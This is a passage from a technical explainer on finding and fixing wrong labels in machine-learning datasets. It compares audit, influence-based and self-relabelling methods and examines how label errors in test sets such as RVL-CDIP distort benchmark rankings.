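Suppose a cat photo is labelled "dog" (the numbers here are made up). Under that label, its allocation has a similarity of 0.70 to the dog pattern and 0.66 to the cat pattern, a margin of 0.04. When the photo is relabelled "cat", its allocation has a similarity of 0.90 to the cat pattern and 0.60 to the dog pattern, a margin of 0.30. The second margin is larger, so the audit flags the photo and proposes "cat". The rule compares two margins for the same photo, so nobody has to choose a cut-off.

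The pattern can survive memorisation because of how the log-loss works. If p is the model's confidence in the label y, the gradient of the loss is

∇L = −(1 − p) ∇φ,

where φ is the raw score for y minus a weighted average of the raw scores for the other classes. As the model fits the label, p approaches 1 and the gradient shrinks towards zero. When p rises from 0.9 to 0.999, the factor 1 − p falls a hundredfold, and self-influence, which depends on its square, falls ten thousandfold. Wrong labels then look just like right ones. But dividing the gradient by its own total cancels the factor, so the allocation doesn't depend on it.

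The remainder combines the content of the image with the error signal from its label. An image of a cat labelled "dog" produces the internal activity of a cat and the error signal of a dog, so the combination matches neither class well. Relabelling the image as a cat makes the activity and the error signal agree.

The algebra alone does not guarantee that the audit will work, because training also changes ∇φ, and the damage is greatest at the end of the network. On the "worst" labels of CIFAR-10N, the audit had an AUC of 0.62 when it used only the final classification layer, 0.92 with the last block of layers, and 0.965 with the last four blocks, the standard setting. Skipping the division lowered the AUC to 0.78.

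Li and colleagues ran the audit on image networks pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for 40 epochs on the noisy labels. The table shows three estimates of the noise rate in CIFAR-10, based on 5,000 training images. "Disagreement" is the share of images for which the model's prediction differs from the given label. All figures are percentages.

| Labels | Truly wrong | Disagreement, 2 epochs | Neighbour vote, 2 epochs | Audit, 2 epochs | Disagreement, 40 epochs | Neighbour vote, 40 epochs | Audit, 40 epochs |
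|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.0 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Majority vote | 8.3 | 9.1 | 9.0 | 9.2 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 4.5 |
| One worker | 16.5 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 17.4 | 0.1 | 3.1 | 11.8 |
| Worst | 39.4 | 39.5 | 45.0 | 38.8 | 0.6 | 9.0 | 28.9 |
| Random errors | 20.3 | 22.0 | 22.3 | 21.8 | 0.2 | 8.8 | 19.4 |
| Random errors | 58.4 | 61.0 | 84.9 | 59.2 | 1.9 | 25.0 | 54.8 |

After two epochs, simple disagreement was about as accurate as the audit. After 40 epochs, it estimated the noise rate at 0 to 2 percent when the true rate was 8 to 58 percent, while the audit's estimate was still more than half the true rate in every case. In all 22 noisy settings, the audit had the highest AUC of the six scores that used only the finished model, averaging 0.949.

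The audit's estimate is usually too low because it misses many errors. On the "worst" labels and their 100-class equivalent, it found 31 to 72 percent of the wrong labels, depending on the network and dataset, and 94 to 98 percent of the labels it flagged were wrong. This makes it useful for rejecting a batch of labels, because if it flags 12 percent of the batch, the true noise rate is very probably at least about that high.

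The owner does not have to share the data itself with an outside auditor, who needs only 2K + 4 numbers per datapoint for K classes. For a CIFAR-10 image, which consists of 3,072 values, that is 24 numbers. Li and colleagues trained a decoder to reconstruct the images from these numbers, and its output was no closer to the originals than the average image of the class was.

### The audit against confident learning

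For one of the two networks, Li and colleagues ran confident learning on the same 11 noisy label sets, using four extra trainings of 10 epochs each. They also tried removing the same number of images as the audit had flagged, choosing those with the highest loss under the finished model. Without any removal, test accuracy averaged 77.3 percent over the 11 sets.

| | Confident learning | Label-swap audit | Highest loss, finished model |
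|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.969 | 0.958 | 0.845 |
| Precision of the flagged set | 0.85 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Test accuracy after removal | 90.3% | 90.2% | 85.8% |
| Extra computing | four trainings, about 23 minutes | 14 seconds for 5,000 images | one pass over the data |

The difference in AUC is not statistically significant, but the audit's flags were more precise on all 11 sets. Confident learning found about 78 percent of the errors, against 70 percent for the audit, but it removed up to 2.8 times as many images.

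The two methods tied on test accuracy overall, but the better one depended on the type of label error. Removal by confident learning gave the better model on all six sets with labels from people or from the web, by 0.1 to 3.2 points. Removal by the audit gave the better model on four of the five sets with random errors, by 0.6 to 3.7 points. Among the sets labelled by people, the gap was largest on CIFAR-100N, which has 100 classes. There confident learning removed 34 percent of the images, and 84 percent of those were wrongly labelled. The audit removed 21 percent, with a precision of 96 percent. For removal, finding more errors gave a better model despite the lower precision. Relabelling needs more precision, but Li and colleagues did not retrain after relabelling.

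The comparison puts loss at a disadvantage because Li and colleagues measured it after 40 epochs, when it was least informative. They did not retrain after removing the images with the highest loss at epoch two.

### Errors between similar classes

Confident learning no longer performed best when Li and colleagues planted errors between similar classes. On CIFAR-10, they changed 40 percent of cat labels to "dog" and 40 percent of dog labels to "cat", and made one-way changes in three other classes, such as truck to car. On CIFAR-100, they changed 40 percent of each class's labels to a related class. These are the AUCs for the finished model, except that TracIn also used the checkpoints and confident learning also used its four extra models.

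| Detector | CIFAR-10 (20% wrong) | CIFAR-100 (40% wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Label-swap audit | 0.992 | 0.935 |
| Confident learning | 0.919 | 0.691 |
| TracIn | 0.909 | 0.709 |
| Loss | 0.809 | 0.590 |

The precision of confident learning fell to 77 and 56 percent, compared with 96 and 95 percent for the audit. A likely reason is that held-out predictions carry less information here. If 40 percent of cats have the label "dog", a well-calibrated model that has not seen a photo's label gives a clear cat 0.6 for "cat" and 0.4 for "dog", so the wrong label is only slightly less probable than the right one.

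Real mistakes between similar classes did not reverse the order in this way. Confident learning had the higher AUC on all six sets with human or web labels, though sometimes only slightly. The planted errors fell on random images within each class, whereas people mislabel particular images. CIFAR-10H has labels from about 50 people for each image, and Li and colleagues trained on one of these labels, chosen at random. Images that fewer than 90 percent of people labelled correctly made up 62 percent of the wrong labels but 10 percent of the right ones. The audit found 11 to 18 percent of the errors on those images and 39 percent of the errors on the rest. Its overall AUC was 0.900, compared with 0.981 for confident learning.

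With many classes, the audit also did poorly on planted errors of this kind. On photos of 1,000 species with 40 percent of labels wrong, it found 97 percent of the errors where the wrong label was a random species, but only 49 percent where it was a related one.

### Weaker results on text

The audit was much less effective for language models. Li and colleagues trained three of them on news articles with human labelling errors, and two of the three also on standard tasks with 40 percent random errors. The audit's mean AUC over the nine settings was 0.72. The other scores from the finished model had AUCs between 0.53 and 0.58, barely above guessing. TracIn's AUC was 0.76, but the difference between it and the audit is not statistically significant.

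On text, the audit usually underestimated the noise rate, flagging 1 to 12 percent of the labels in most settings when nearly 40 percent were wrong. On the news articles, it found about 2 percent of the errors that the language model RoBERTa had memorised. After one epoch, its estimates for the standard tasks were 40 to 47 percent, close to the true rates of 39 to 40 percent. For text, then, using an early checkpoint helps far more than applying a more sophisticated detector to the finished model.

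### When confidence is enough

If an early checkpoint exists, confidence is usually enough. Li and colleagues report AUCs for both early loss and confident learning on six sets of CIFAR labels. Ranking by the loss after two epochs gave an AUC of 0.932 to 0.999. Ranking by confident learning's held-out predictions required four extra trainings and gave 0.925 to 0.998, slightly lower on every set. Running the audit on the same early checkpoint added at most 0.012 to the AUC.

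The right epoch depends on the model and the data. Two epochs were enough on CIFAR-10 partly because the networks had already trained on ImageNet. On photos of 101 dishes with 40 percent random errors, the networks predicted fewer than half of their training labels after two epochs. The audit flagged over half of the images, many of them correctly labelled but not yet learned. On CIFAR-10H, one network disagreed with 27 percent of the labels after two epochs when only 5 percent were wrong, though ranking still separated wrong labels from right ones well. An early checkpoint is therefore safer for choosing which labels to check first than for deciding how many to change.

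Training accuracy on the given labels shows whether the loss is still useful for finding wrong ones. If it is close to 100 percent on data that probably contains errors, the model has memorised the errors. If you can repeat training, you can either save the outputs at every epoch and average them, or use held-out predictions. The averaged margin needs only one training run, and it did better than confident learning in *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods*. If you have only the finished model, the label-swap audit is the best of the tested options for images, but none of them is good for text.

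Neither confidence nor the other detectors help much when most of a class is mislabelled. One class in the clothing photos had 149 correct labels and 1,185 wrong ones, and most of the benchmarked detectors did no better there than random guessing. The detectors all learn what a class looks like from its given labels, so when most of those labels are wrong, the correct ones look like errors.

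## Where does the new label come from, and how often is it right?

A detector finds labels that look wrong, but a person or an algorithm still has to supply the right ones. With more than two classes, the replacement for a wrong label can also be wrong. The label-swap audit, for example, proposed the true class for a median of 73 percent of the wrong labels.

| Source of the new label | What it needs | What it costs |
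|---|---|---|
| The opposite class | Exactly two classes | Nothing |
| The model's top prediction | A model that has not memorised the given label | At most a few extra training runs |
| A vote of the nearest neighbours | Features that place similar items close together | About a minute for 10,000 to 30,000 items |
| The class with the best influence on validation loss | Trustworthy validation labels and a gradient for each candidate class | Seconds for simple models, hours for networks in one test |
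| A language model | A description of the classes | One query per item |
| A person | Instructions and sometimes expertise | Paid time for every item |

A language model's labelling accuracy varies a lot between tasks. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* tested two small models from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B on text and Qwen2-VL-7B on images, without showing them any labelled examples. They mislabelled 19 percent of news articles (four topics), 40 percent of Yahoo! Answers questions (ten topics), 30 percent of clothing pictures, 36 percent of aerial photos and 76 percent of medical scans of organs. A conventional classifier trained on a small labelled sample made fewer errors on four of the five datasets. Current language models should do better, but this variation is a good reason to check any model on a sample of the dataset being relabelled before trusting it. Flagged items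 also tend to be harder than average.

People make mistakes too, but they can conclude that no class fits, while a vote or a model's top prediction always results in one. Larson and Leach, for example, could not name a correct category for most of the bad pages they reviewed.

### The label that lowers validation loss

Influence can choose a label as well as find a wrong one. Changing the label of input x from y to y′ takes the datapoint (x, y) out of the training set and puts (x, y′) in. Each of the n training datapoints has a weight of 1/n, so the loss on a validation set V changes by approximately

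−(1/n) ∇L(V)ᵀ H⁻¹ [∇L(x, y′) − ∇L(x, y)],

where ∇L(V) is the gradient of the average validation loss and H is the Hessian of the training loss, as before. The rule is to compute this for every possible y′ and pick the class that lowers the loss most.

*Resolving Training Biases via Influence-based Data Relabeling* (Kong, Shen and Huang, 2022) introduces RDIA, a method based on this idea. With two classes, the bracket in the formula simplifies to −∇L(x, y)/(1 − p), where p is the model's confidence in the given label. Relabelling a datapoint therefore changes the validation loss 1/(1 − p) times as much as removing it. For example, if the model gives a wrong spam label a confidence of 0.8 and removing the email would lower the loss by 0.001, flipping the label would lower it by 0.005.

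Kong and colleagues proved that relabelling harmful datapoints, meaning those whose removal would lower the test loss, always beats removing them. The proof assumes that the influence estimates are exact, that each change is tiny and that the effects add up. In practice, the estimates come from a small validation set and some are wrong, so the proof doesn't contradict the earlier finding that flipping beats removal only when the flags are precise.

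With more than two classes, RDIA pushes the model away from the suspect label without pushing it towards any particular alternative. If that label is "ship", it replaces the loss −ln(p) with −ln(1 − p), where p is the model's predicted probability of "ship". Kong and colleagues were trying to improve the model rather than recover the true labels.

Their test with logistic regression shows the difference. The model was trained to tell handwritten ones from sevens on 11,684 images, some with planted errors. The table gives the test loss (lower is better), with the number of labels changed in brackets.

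| Wrong labels | No repair | Strict cut-off | Medium cut-off | Loose cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.0245 | 0.0235 (6) | 0.0207 (71) | 0.0903 (530) |
| 20% | 0.2567 | 0.0443 (1,439) | 0.0315 (1,721) | 0.0392 (1,804) |
| 50% | 0.6942 | 0.0903 (3,626) | 0.0519 (4,139) | 0.0410 (4,193) |
| 80% | 1.5975 | 0.1009 (6,140) | 0.0465 (6,545) | 0.0405 (6,589) |

The labels in the first row were already correct, yet changing 71 of them lowered the loss, while changing 530 almost quadrupled it. The result in the last row looks surprising, because a detector that learns from the given labels cannot work when 80 percent of them are wrong. RDIA succeeded because it could use the clean validation labels to identify the classes. None of the baselines was trained on those clean images alone, which might have been enough for such an easy task.

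Relabelling worked much better with more clean labels. When 40 percent of the training labels were wrong, 100 clean validation images reduced the test loss from 0.52 to 0.34, and 1,000 reduced it to 0.08. With only 100, the validation loss was 0.07, much lower than the test loss, so the new labels suited those 100 images much better than unseen images.

RDIA was also slow for neural networks. Finding the harmful datapoints took 4 to 9 hours for two small image networks, compared with seconds or minutes for logistic regression. On CIFAR-10 without planted errors, RDIA lowered one network's test loss from 0.77 to 0.61 but raised a weaker network's test loss from 1.16 to 1.26.

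### Relabelling accuracy with flat validation minima

Ye, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima*, did ask how often the class with the best influence is the true one. They trained networks on CIFAR-10N and CIFAR-100N and found that the usual influence estimates became nearly useless once a network had fitted the noisy labels. Their remedy is to continue training the network for 1,000 steps on clean validation data, looking for a flat minimum. This is a setting of the parameters where small shifts barely raise the loss, which makes it safer to extrapolate from the local slope. The score for a candidate label y′ is then roughly

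∇L(x, y′)ᵀ H_V⁻¹ ∇L(x, y′),

where H_V is the Hessian on the validation set. The best label is the one with the smallest score, because it disturbs the tuned network least.

The table shows how often each method picked the true class. The first column gives the approximate accuracy of the human labels. LiSSA is the standard way to estimate influence with a Hessian, and "best checkpoint" means that Ye and colleagues measured it at the point in training where it performed best.

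| Labels | Given label | LiSSA | LiSSA, best checkpoint | Validation minimum | Flat validation minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10N, majority vote | 91% | 5.3% | 31.3% | 94.2% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10N, one worker | 82% | 9.0% | 75.9% | 91.9% | 92.5% |
| CIFAR-10N, worst | 60% | 19.3% | 71.5% | 85.0% | 86.1% |
| CIFAR-100N | 60% | 0.3% | 2.6% | 58.1% | 70.6% |

If these figures cover the whole training set, as the description suggests, replacing every label would have cut the noise rate from 9 to about 5 percent on the majority-vote labels and from 40 to about 29 percent on CIFAR-100N. The new labels were probably less accurate on the wrongly labelled images alone, since those tend to be harder.

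The gains may come more from the clean data than from the influence estimates. The gradient of the log-loss shrinks as the network's confidence in a label rises, so the label with the smallest score will usually be the one the tuned network already predicts. Ye and colleagues compared their method only with other influence estimates, so it isn't clear how much it improves on taking the tuned network's top prediction. The method also takes more computation, because it needs a gradient for every candidate class, or 100 per image on CIFAR-100N.

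They used 10,000 clean validation images. With 1,000, the AUC for finding wrong labels in the "worst" set fell only from 0.965 to 0.937, but they give no relabelling accuracy for the smaller validation sets.

Errors in the validation labels pass into the new training labels. Suppose the validation set includes newsletters wrongly marked as spam. Flipping a training newsletter from ham to spam then lowers the validation loss, so the rule selects that flip, and the improved validation score makes the flip look correct. Random errors should do less harm because they don't shift the gradient in a consistent direction. But validation labels often come from the same people and instructions as the training labels, so they contain the same systematic mistakes. Both papers used clean validation labels, so their results are a best case.

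### Correcting labels without clean data

If there are no clean labels, the new labels have to come from the noisy data itself. CANOLA, the method in *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels*, derives them from that data in rounds.

1. Train two networks briefly on all the data. Then continue training the first on everything and the second only on datapoints that are probably clean, at first those where the first network predicts the given label and later those where both networks do.
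2. Use the second network's probabilities to estimate a table T, in which T(c, c′) is the chance that an item of true class c has the given label c′.
3. Train the second network on all the data, but pass its predictions through T before comparing them with the given labels. If a third of ships carry the label "plane", the network can then predict "ship" for such a photo without a large loss.
4. Once the loss has levelled off, replace each label with a blend, α × prediction + (1 − α) × current label. Labels are now lists of probabilities, so a datapoint can be part ship and part plane.
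5. Repeat about ten times and take the class with the highest probability.

The comparison included three other methods. Docta uses the neighbour vote both to flag a label and to replace it. SELC blends the given labels with the model's own predictions from early in training. SIDYP takes candidate labels from the neighbours and refines them with a diffusion model, a network that removes noise in small steps. The table gives the percentage of wrong labels before and after correction.

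| Dataset and source of labels | Before | Docta (vote) | SELC | SIDYP | CANOLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, language model | 19.0 | 22.1 | 19.0 | 29.9 | 16.3 |
| News articles, automatic rules | 44.1 | 33.6 | 34.5 | 29.8 | 16.4 |
| Yahoo! questions, language model | 40.0 | 48.4 | 40.4 | 41.2 | 35.9 |
| Pictures of clothes, language model | 30.1 | 26.4 | 26.5 | 20.8 | 21.8 |
| Aerial photos, language model | 35.9 | 33.7 | 35.2 | 29.7 | 21.2 |
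| Organ scans, language model | 76.2 | 74.8 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 66.9 |
| Clothing1M, web labels | 38.3 | 35.5 | 34.9 | 32.5 | 28.5 |

CANOLA lowered the error rate in all 18 combinations of dataset and labelling method, by about a quarter on average. Docta raised it in three, SELC in one and SIDYP in four.

The neighbour vote did worst on the Yahoo! questions, where it raised the number of wrong labels from 4,000 to 4,840 out of 10,000. A vote works if errors are scattered, so that a wrong label has mostly correct neighbours. A language model probably mislabels similar questions in the same way, and the errors then outvote the correct labels nearby. The noise rate alone doesn't explain the failure, because the vote lowered the error rate by about four points on the same questions when 56 or 78 percent of the labels were wrong but came from other sources.

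Two of the aerial photos show how relabelling can go wrong. The language model had correctly labelled one as a meadow, but it looked like a forest, and Docta, SELC and SIDYP all changed the label to "forest". CANOLA also flagged it at first but ended up with "meadow". The other photo showed a railway station wrongly labelled "stadium". Docta and SIDYP changed the label to "airport", which is also wrong, while SELC and CANOLA kept "stadium".

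On two modest graphics processors, Docta took about a minute per dataset, CANOLA about 14 minutes, SELC 21 minutes and SIDYP one to three hours.

Cleaner labels usually gave a better model. A small network trained on CANOLA's labels had a higher F1 on a clean test set than one trained on the original labels in 14 of the 18 cases. F1 fell most on the organ scans. When the original labels came from a conventional classifier, both CANOLA and Docta cut the label error rate from 17.9 to 14.8 percent, but F1 fell from 86.8 to 82.7 with CANOLA's labels and rose to 87.1 with Docta's. Since the error rates were equal, the difference must come from which labels each method changed.

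### How a model entrenches its own mistakes

Relabelling with a model's own predictions amplifies the majority label among examples the model can't tell apart. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 newsletters, all of them ham (not spam), but 400 are mislabelled "spam". A well-calibrated filter that can't tell the newsletters apart gives each a spam probability of 0.4 and predicts ham. Relabelling them with its predictions corrects all 400 errors.

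If 600 of them have the label "spam", the same filter predicts spam for every newsletter. Relabelling then raises the number of errors from 600 to 1,000. It also removes the 400 correct labels, which were the only sign in the data that something was wrong. A filter trained on the new labels will give newsletters a spam probability close to 1, so another round of detection will find nothing to fix. This is often called confirmation bias.

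A model that has memorised its wrong labels causes the opposite problem, because relabelling with its predictions changes nothing.

Blending the old label with the model's prediction, as in CANOLA, delays a label change. Suppose an email is labelled "spam" and the filter gives it a spam probability of 0.3. If that prediction stays the same, blending with α = 0.5 lowers the label's spam probability to 0.65 after one round and 0.475 after two, so the label changes to ham in the second round. In this case blending only delays the flip, but the delay is useful because the filter trains again between rounds and may change its prediction.

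CANOLA's own tests support this. On the aerial photos, overwriting the labels with the top predictions in each round left 28.7 percent of them wrong, while blending left 21.2 percent wrong. Relabelling with the second network right after it had trained on the probably clean datapoints was riskier still, and raised the error rate on the news articles from 19.0 to 20.1 percent.

### When self-relabelling provably helps

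The theorem in *Retraining with Predicted Hard Labels Provably Increases Model Accuracy* covers a setting in which the majority is always right. There are two classes, +1 and −1, whose inputs lie on opposite sides of a flat boundary with a gap between them. Every label has the same chance p, below one half, of being wrong. The first classifier is an average of the n training inputs, each multiplied by its given label ŷ:

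θ₀ = (1/n) Σ ŷᵢxᵢ.

The first classifier predicts the class of a new input x from the sign of θ₀ᵀx. The second classifier, θ₁, uses the same formula as θ₀, but with the first classifier's predictions in place of the given labels.

If the fraction of wrong labels, p, is close enough to one half, θ₁ is more accurate than θ₀ when the number of datapoints, n, is between roughly d/(1 − 2p)² and d²/(1 − 2p)², ignoring constants and a logarithm. Here d is the number of features. For 100 features and 40 percent wrong labels, the range is about 2,500 to 250,000 datapoints. With too few datapoints, the first classifier's predictions are no more accurate than the given labels, so training on them doesn't help. The upper limit may only reflect the method of proof.

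Whether relabelling helps also depends on the gap between the classes. In a simulation with a wide gap, relabelling raised test accuracy from 89 to 97.7 percent, because the first classifier corrected many wrong labels far from the boundary. With a narrow gap and the same amount of noise, it didn't help. The theorem doesn't cover the newsletter example, because the errors there depend on the input.

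The experiments mostly used label differential privacy, which adds heavy noise of a known kind by randomly changing some labels before training, so that nobody can be sure of any one person's true label. The paper compares retraining a network on all of its own predictions, on the half with the largest margin between the top two classes (selection by confidence), and on only those that match the given label (selection by agreement). The table gives test accuracy, and its last row is for labels with ordinary human errors instead of privacy noise.

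| Dataset | Given labels | All predictions | Most confident half | Agreement only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strong privacy | 57.8% | 60.1% | 62.1% | 63.8% |
| CIFAR-100, strong privacy | 23.5% | 24.4% | 25.0% | 30.0% |
| CIFAR-100N, human errors | 55.5% | 56.9% | not tested | 57.7% |

Selection by agreement did best each time, although it is a form of removal and changes no labels at all.

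When there are many classes, agreement between the given label and the network's prediction is good evidence that both are correct, because independent errors rarely fall on the same wrong class. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, 22 percent of the given labels and 25 percent of the predictions were correct. If their errors were independent, both would be correct on 5.6 percent of the images, and both would give the same one of the 99 wrong classes on only about 0.6 percent. About 90 percent of the matching labels would therefore be correct. The two actually matched on 11 percent of the images, and 76 percent of those labels were correct. The larger number of matches and their lower accuracy are what one would expect if the network had memorised some of the wrong labels. Choosing labels by the network's confidence doesn't use the given label as evidence, and the network was wrong on most images.

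At the weakest privacy setting on CIFAR-100, replacing all the given labels with a network's predictions raised test accuracy from 55.8 to 57.0 percent, even though the predictions were slightly less accurate than the given labels (66.5 against 68.1 percent). Perhaps a network's mistakes are easier for the next network to fit than random ones, which it has to memorise one at a time.

The theorem compares only two extremes, using the given labels or replacing all of them. *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining* (2025) studies how best to combine predictions and given labels in two-class problems, again for idealised data.

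### How few labels can reverse a prediction

A repair can raise overall accuracy and still make some individual predictions worse. *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction* (Yang, Xu and Yu, 2023) extends influence functions to find the smallest set of training labels that must change to reverse a given prediction. The method applies to two-class models with a convex (bowl-shaped) loss, such as logistic regression. Relabelling fewer than 2 percent of the training datapoints was enough to reverse a prediction.

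After its repair, the ten-email filter classifies the test email with 6.5 sales words as spam because three of the four nearest training emails are spam. Changing any one of those three labels reverses the prediction. The email with 8.5 sales words has four spam neighbours, so reversing its prediction takes two changes.

Automatic repairs can easily introduce that many errors. In the earlier example with 10,000 labels, flipping at a precision of 0.9 makes 100 correct labels wrong, or 1 percent of the data. Yang and colleagues chose their labels to reverse a single prediction, whereas a detector's mistakes aren't aimed at any particular prediction, so most predictions should stay the same. But if the mistakes fall mainly on one kind of item, such as newsletters, they could reverse most of the predictions for it while hardly affecting the overall score. If individual decisions matter, it is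 worth having a person check the predictions that changed after a repair.

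## Do the gains hold on the original test set?

Most of the gains described so far come from experiments in which the test labels were cleaner than the training labels. Researchers planted errors in the CIFAR-10 training set, for example, and tested on labels that are nearly all correct. People who repair their own dataset rarely have cleaner test labels. Their test labels usually come from the same people, instructions or automatic rules as their training labels, so they contain the same kinds of errors. A model that has learned those errors is scored as correct when its prediction matches a wrong test label.

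Random errors in the test labels only shrink the measured gap between two models, because no model can predict which unseen items are mislabelled, but consistent errors can change which model scores higher.

### How the better model can lose

Suppose a test set has 10,000 items in several classes, and 1,000 of them are mislabelled. Model A was trained on the original labels and model B on repaired ones.

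| | Model A (unrepaired) | Model B (repaired) |
|---|---|---|
| Right on the 9,000 correctly labelled items | 8,100 | 8,370 |
| Repeats the recorded error on a mislabelled item | 750 | 150 |
| Gives the true label on a mislabelled item | 150 | 750 |
| Gives some other class on a mislabelled item | 100 | 100 |
| Accuracy on the original labels | 88.5% | 85.2% |
| Accuracy on the corrected labels | 82.5% | 91.2% |

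Model B is better on both kinds of item, yet it loses by 3.3 points on the original labels. Let ρ be the share of test items with a wrong label, c a model's accuracy on the other items, r the share of mislabelled items on which it repeats the error, and t the share on which it gives the true label. Then

original accuracy = (1 − ρ)c + ρr,

corrected accuracy = (1 − ρ)c + ρt.

The repaired model wins on the original labels only if

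(1 − ρ)(c_B − c_A) > ρ(r_A − r_B).

Here the left side is 0.027 and the right side is 0.06. B would win if it were right on more than 96.7 percent of the correctly labelled items, or if fewer than about 4.8 percent of the test labels were wrong.

A bad repair can also look good when scored against wrong labels. In the earlier example, 1,000 newsletters are all ham, but 600 are labelled spam. A filter that calls every newsletter spam is wrong every time, yet it matches 60 percent of the recorded labels, compared with 40 percent for a filter that gets every newsletter right.

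### Ten popular test sets in 2021

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller found wrong labels even in test sets that researchers use as reference standards (*Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, 2021). They used confident learning to flag items in ten image, text and audio datasets, then showed each flagged item to five paid workers. They counted an item as an error if fewer than three of the five thought its given label fitted, which confirmed 51 percent of the flags. The estimated error rate averaged at least 3.3 percent, ranging from 0.15 percent for a set of handwritten digits to 10 percent for a collection of quick drawings.

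The workers' answers also show why a detector should not correct a test set by itself. On ImageNet, confident learning flagged 5,440 labels. The workers thought 2,524 of those labels were right, and they agreed with the detector's replacement for only 1,428. Changing all the flagged labels automatically would therefore have spoiled more labels than it fixed. For the remaining 1,488, the workers thought both labels fitted, thought neither did, or could not agree.

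Northcutt and colleagues then compared original accuracy, measured on the published labels, with corrected accuracy. To measure corrected accuracy, they changed a label where the workers agreed on a different one and dropped items with no agreed label. The ranking of 34 ImageNet models hardly changed, as expected when only about 3 percent of the remaining items had corrected labels.

On those corrected items alone, the models that best matched the original labels were the worst at giving the corrected labels, and larger networks tended to repeat more of the labelling errors. Northcutt and colleagues then varied the share of originally mislabelled items in the test set. When that share rose by 6 percent, ResNet-18, a small image network, beat the larger ResNet-50 on corrected ImageNet labels. On CIFAR-10, a rise of 5 percent was enough for the smaller VGG-11 to beat VGG-19.

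None of these models had trained on repaired data, so the study is about choosing between models, not whether repair helps. Its test sets are only partly corrected, because the workers saw only the examples the detector had flagged. The errors the detector missed remain and still favour any model that has learned them.

### A test set that people checked in full

RVL-CDIP, the collection of scanned pages from tobacco lawsuits, does not have this weakness, because people read all 400,000 pages. Seven volunteers spent about two years checking the labels against criteria that Larson and Leach wrote for each of the 16 categories, since the dataset came without any. The project lead rechecked every label that a volunteer had rejected or doubted, and a sample of those accepted.

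They found that 10.5 percent of the labels were wrong. About 5.2 percent of the pages fitted no category, 3.8 percent belonged in a different one, and 1.5 percent fitted more than one. The error rate ranged from 1.5 percent for resumes to 31 percent for letters.

The best published accuracy on RVL-CDIP is 98.8 percent, higher than a model could score by classifying every page correctly. Of the 40,000 pages in the test set, 1,166 belonged in a different category from the one recorded, and 2,511 belonged in none of the categories. A model with that score differs from the recorded label on only 480 pages, so it must reproduce at least 3,197 of the 3,677 wrong labels, or 87 percent.

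Larson and Leach scored 25 models under several conditions. For the corrected test set, they changed the labels of the 1,166 pages with a clear alternative and removed the 3,553 other wrong or doubtful pages, leaving 36,446 pages. The table gives percentages. The third column is calculated from each model's scores with and without the 4,719 wrong or doubtful pages.

| Model | Original test labels | Matches the recorded label on wrong or doubtful pages | Corrected test labels | Corrected test labels, after retraining on corrected labels |
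|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donut (reads the page image) | 95.2 | 77 | 94.9 | not retrained |
| LayoutLMv3 (text, layout and image) | 94.8 | 77 | 94.6 | 97.5 |
| Linear classifier on words and image features | 93.1 | 65 | 94.8 | 97.1 |
| BERT (text) | 92.3 | 70 | 93.1 | 95.7 |
| ResNet-50 (image) | 90.9 | 67 | 91.7 | 94.3 |
| Linear classifier on words | 88.9 | 58 | 91.2 | 93.4 |
| SigLIP (image, never trained on RVL-CDIP) | 56.2 | 17 | 61.3 | not retrained |

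SigLIP, which was not trained on the dataset's labels, matched only 17 percent of the wrong or doubtful ones, while the models trained on the dataset matched 58 to 77 percent. Some of those labels are defensible because 640 of the pages fit more than one category, but that cannot explain so large a difference.

LayoutLMv3 and Donut had the highest scores on the original test labels, and they were the only models to lose accuracy when those labels were corrected. The linear classifier on words and image features trailed LayoutLMv3 by 1.7 points on the original labels but led by 0.2 on the corrected ones. That lead is too small to mean much, as it comes from a single training run, but the larger model no longer had an advantage.

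LayoutLMv3 gave the old, wrong label on 75.8 percent of the 1,166 relabelled pages and the right one on 15.7 percent, almost the same as model A in the toy case. The linear classifier on words gave the old label on 56.8 percent and the right one on 34.6 percent.

Larson and Leach retrained 13 models on the corrected labels, and all 13 gained 2.2 to 2.8 points on the corrected test set. But their eleven test conditions don't include testing a model trained on corrected labels against the original labels, so the study does not directly show whether the gain holds on the original test set.

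A rough calculation suggests that LayoutLMv3's gain would not hold on the original labels. Before retraining, the model was right on about 34,480 of the 36,446 pages by the corrected labels. By the original labels it would be right on about 35,180, or 96.5 percent, because it gave the old label on about 700 more pages than it gave the new one. The retrained model was right on about 35,530 pages by the corrected labels. If it gave the new label on 80 percent of the relabelled pages and the old one on 15 percent, it would be right on about 34,780 by the original labels, or 95.4 percent. The gain of almost three points on the corrected labels would then be a loss of about one point on the original labels.

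The 80 and 15 percent figures are guesses. The two versions would tie if the retrained model gave the new label on about 65 percent of the relabelled pages and the old one on the rest. Larson and Leach have released both versions, so this would be easy to check.

### Near-copies and stamped codes

A model can repeat a labelling error on an unseen page only if something about the page reveals the recorded label. In RVL-CDIP, near-copies in the training set and identification codes stamped on pages can both reveal it. Near-copies, such as the same form filled in differently, exist for 35.2 percent of all test pages and 48.4 percent of the relabelled ones.

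Lawyers stamped the codes on about 90 percent of the pages. Pages with neighbouring numbers tend to have the same label, and a classifier that used only the codes reached 69 percent accuracy. Erasing the codes from the test pages lowered the image models' scores by 11.6 to 18.3 points on the 3,553 pages that later had to be removed, but by only 2.2 to 3.6 points on the rest. The models used the codes mainly to reproduce labels that the pages themselves did not support.

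Larson and Leach also fixed all three problems together by correcting the labels in the training and test sets, erasing the codes in both, and dropping the test pages with a near-copy in the training set. The retrained models scored 0.9 to 2.9 points higher than in the original setup. LayoutLMv3 went from 94.8 to 96.5 percent.

The separate effects do not add up to the joint one. For LayoutLMv3, correcting the labels added 2.7 points, erasing the codes took away 0.3, and dropping the near-copies took away 1.8. These sum to about 0.5, but the joint gain was 1.7. Most of the difference arises because test pages without a near-copy have more wrong or doubtful labels (13.1 percent, against 9.4 percent for the others), so part of the apparent loss from dropping near-copies was due to wrong labels.

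### Documents from elsewhere

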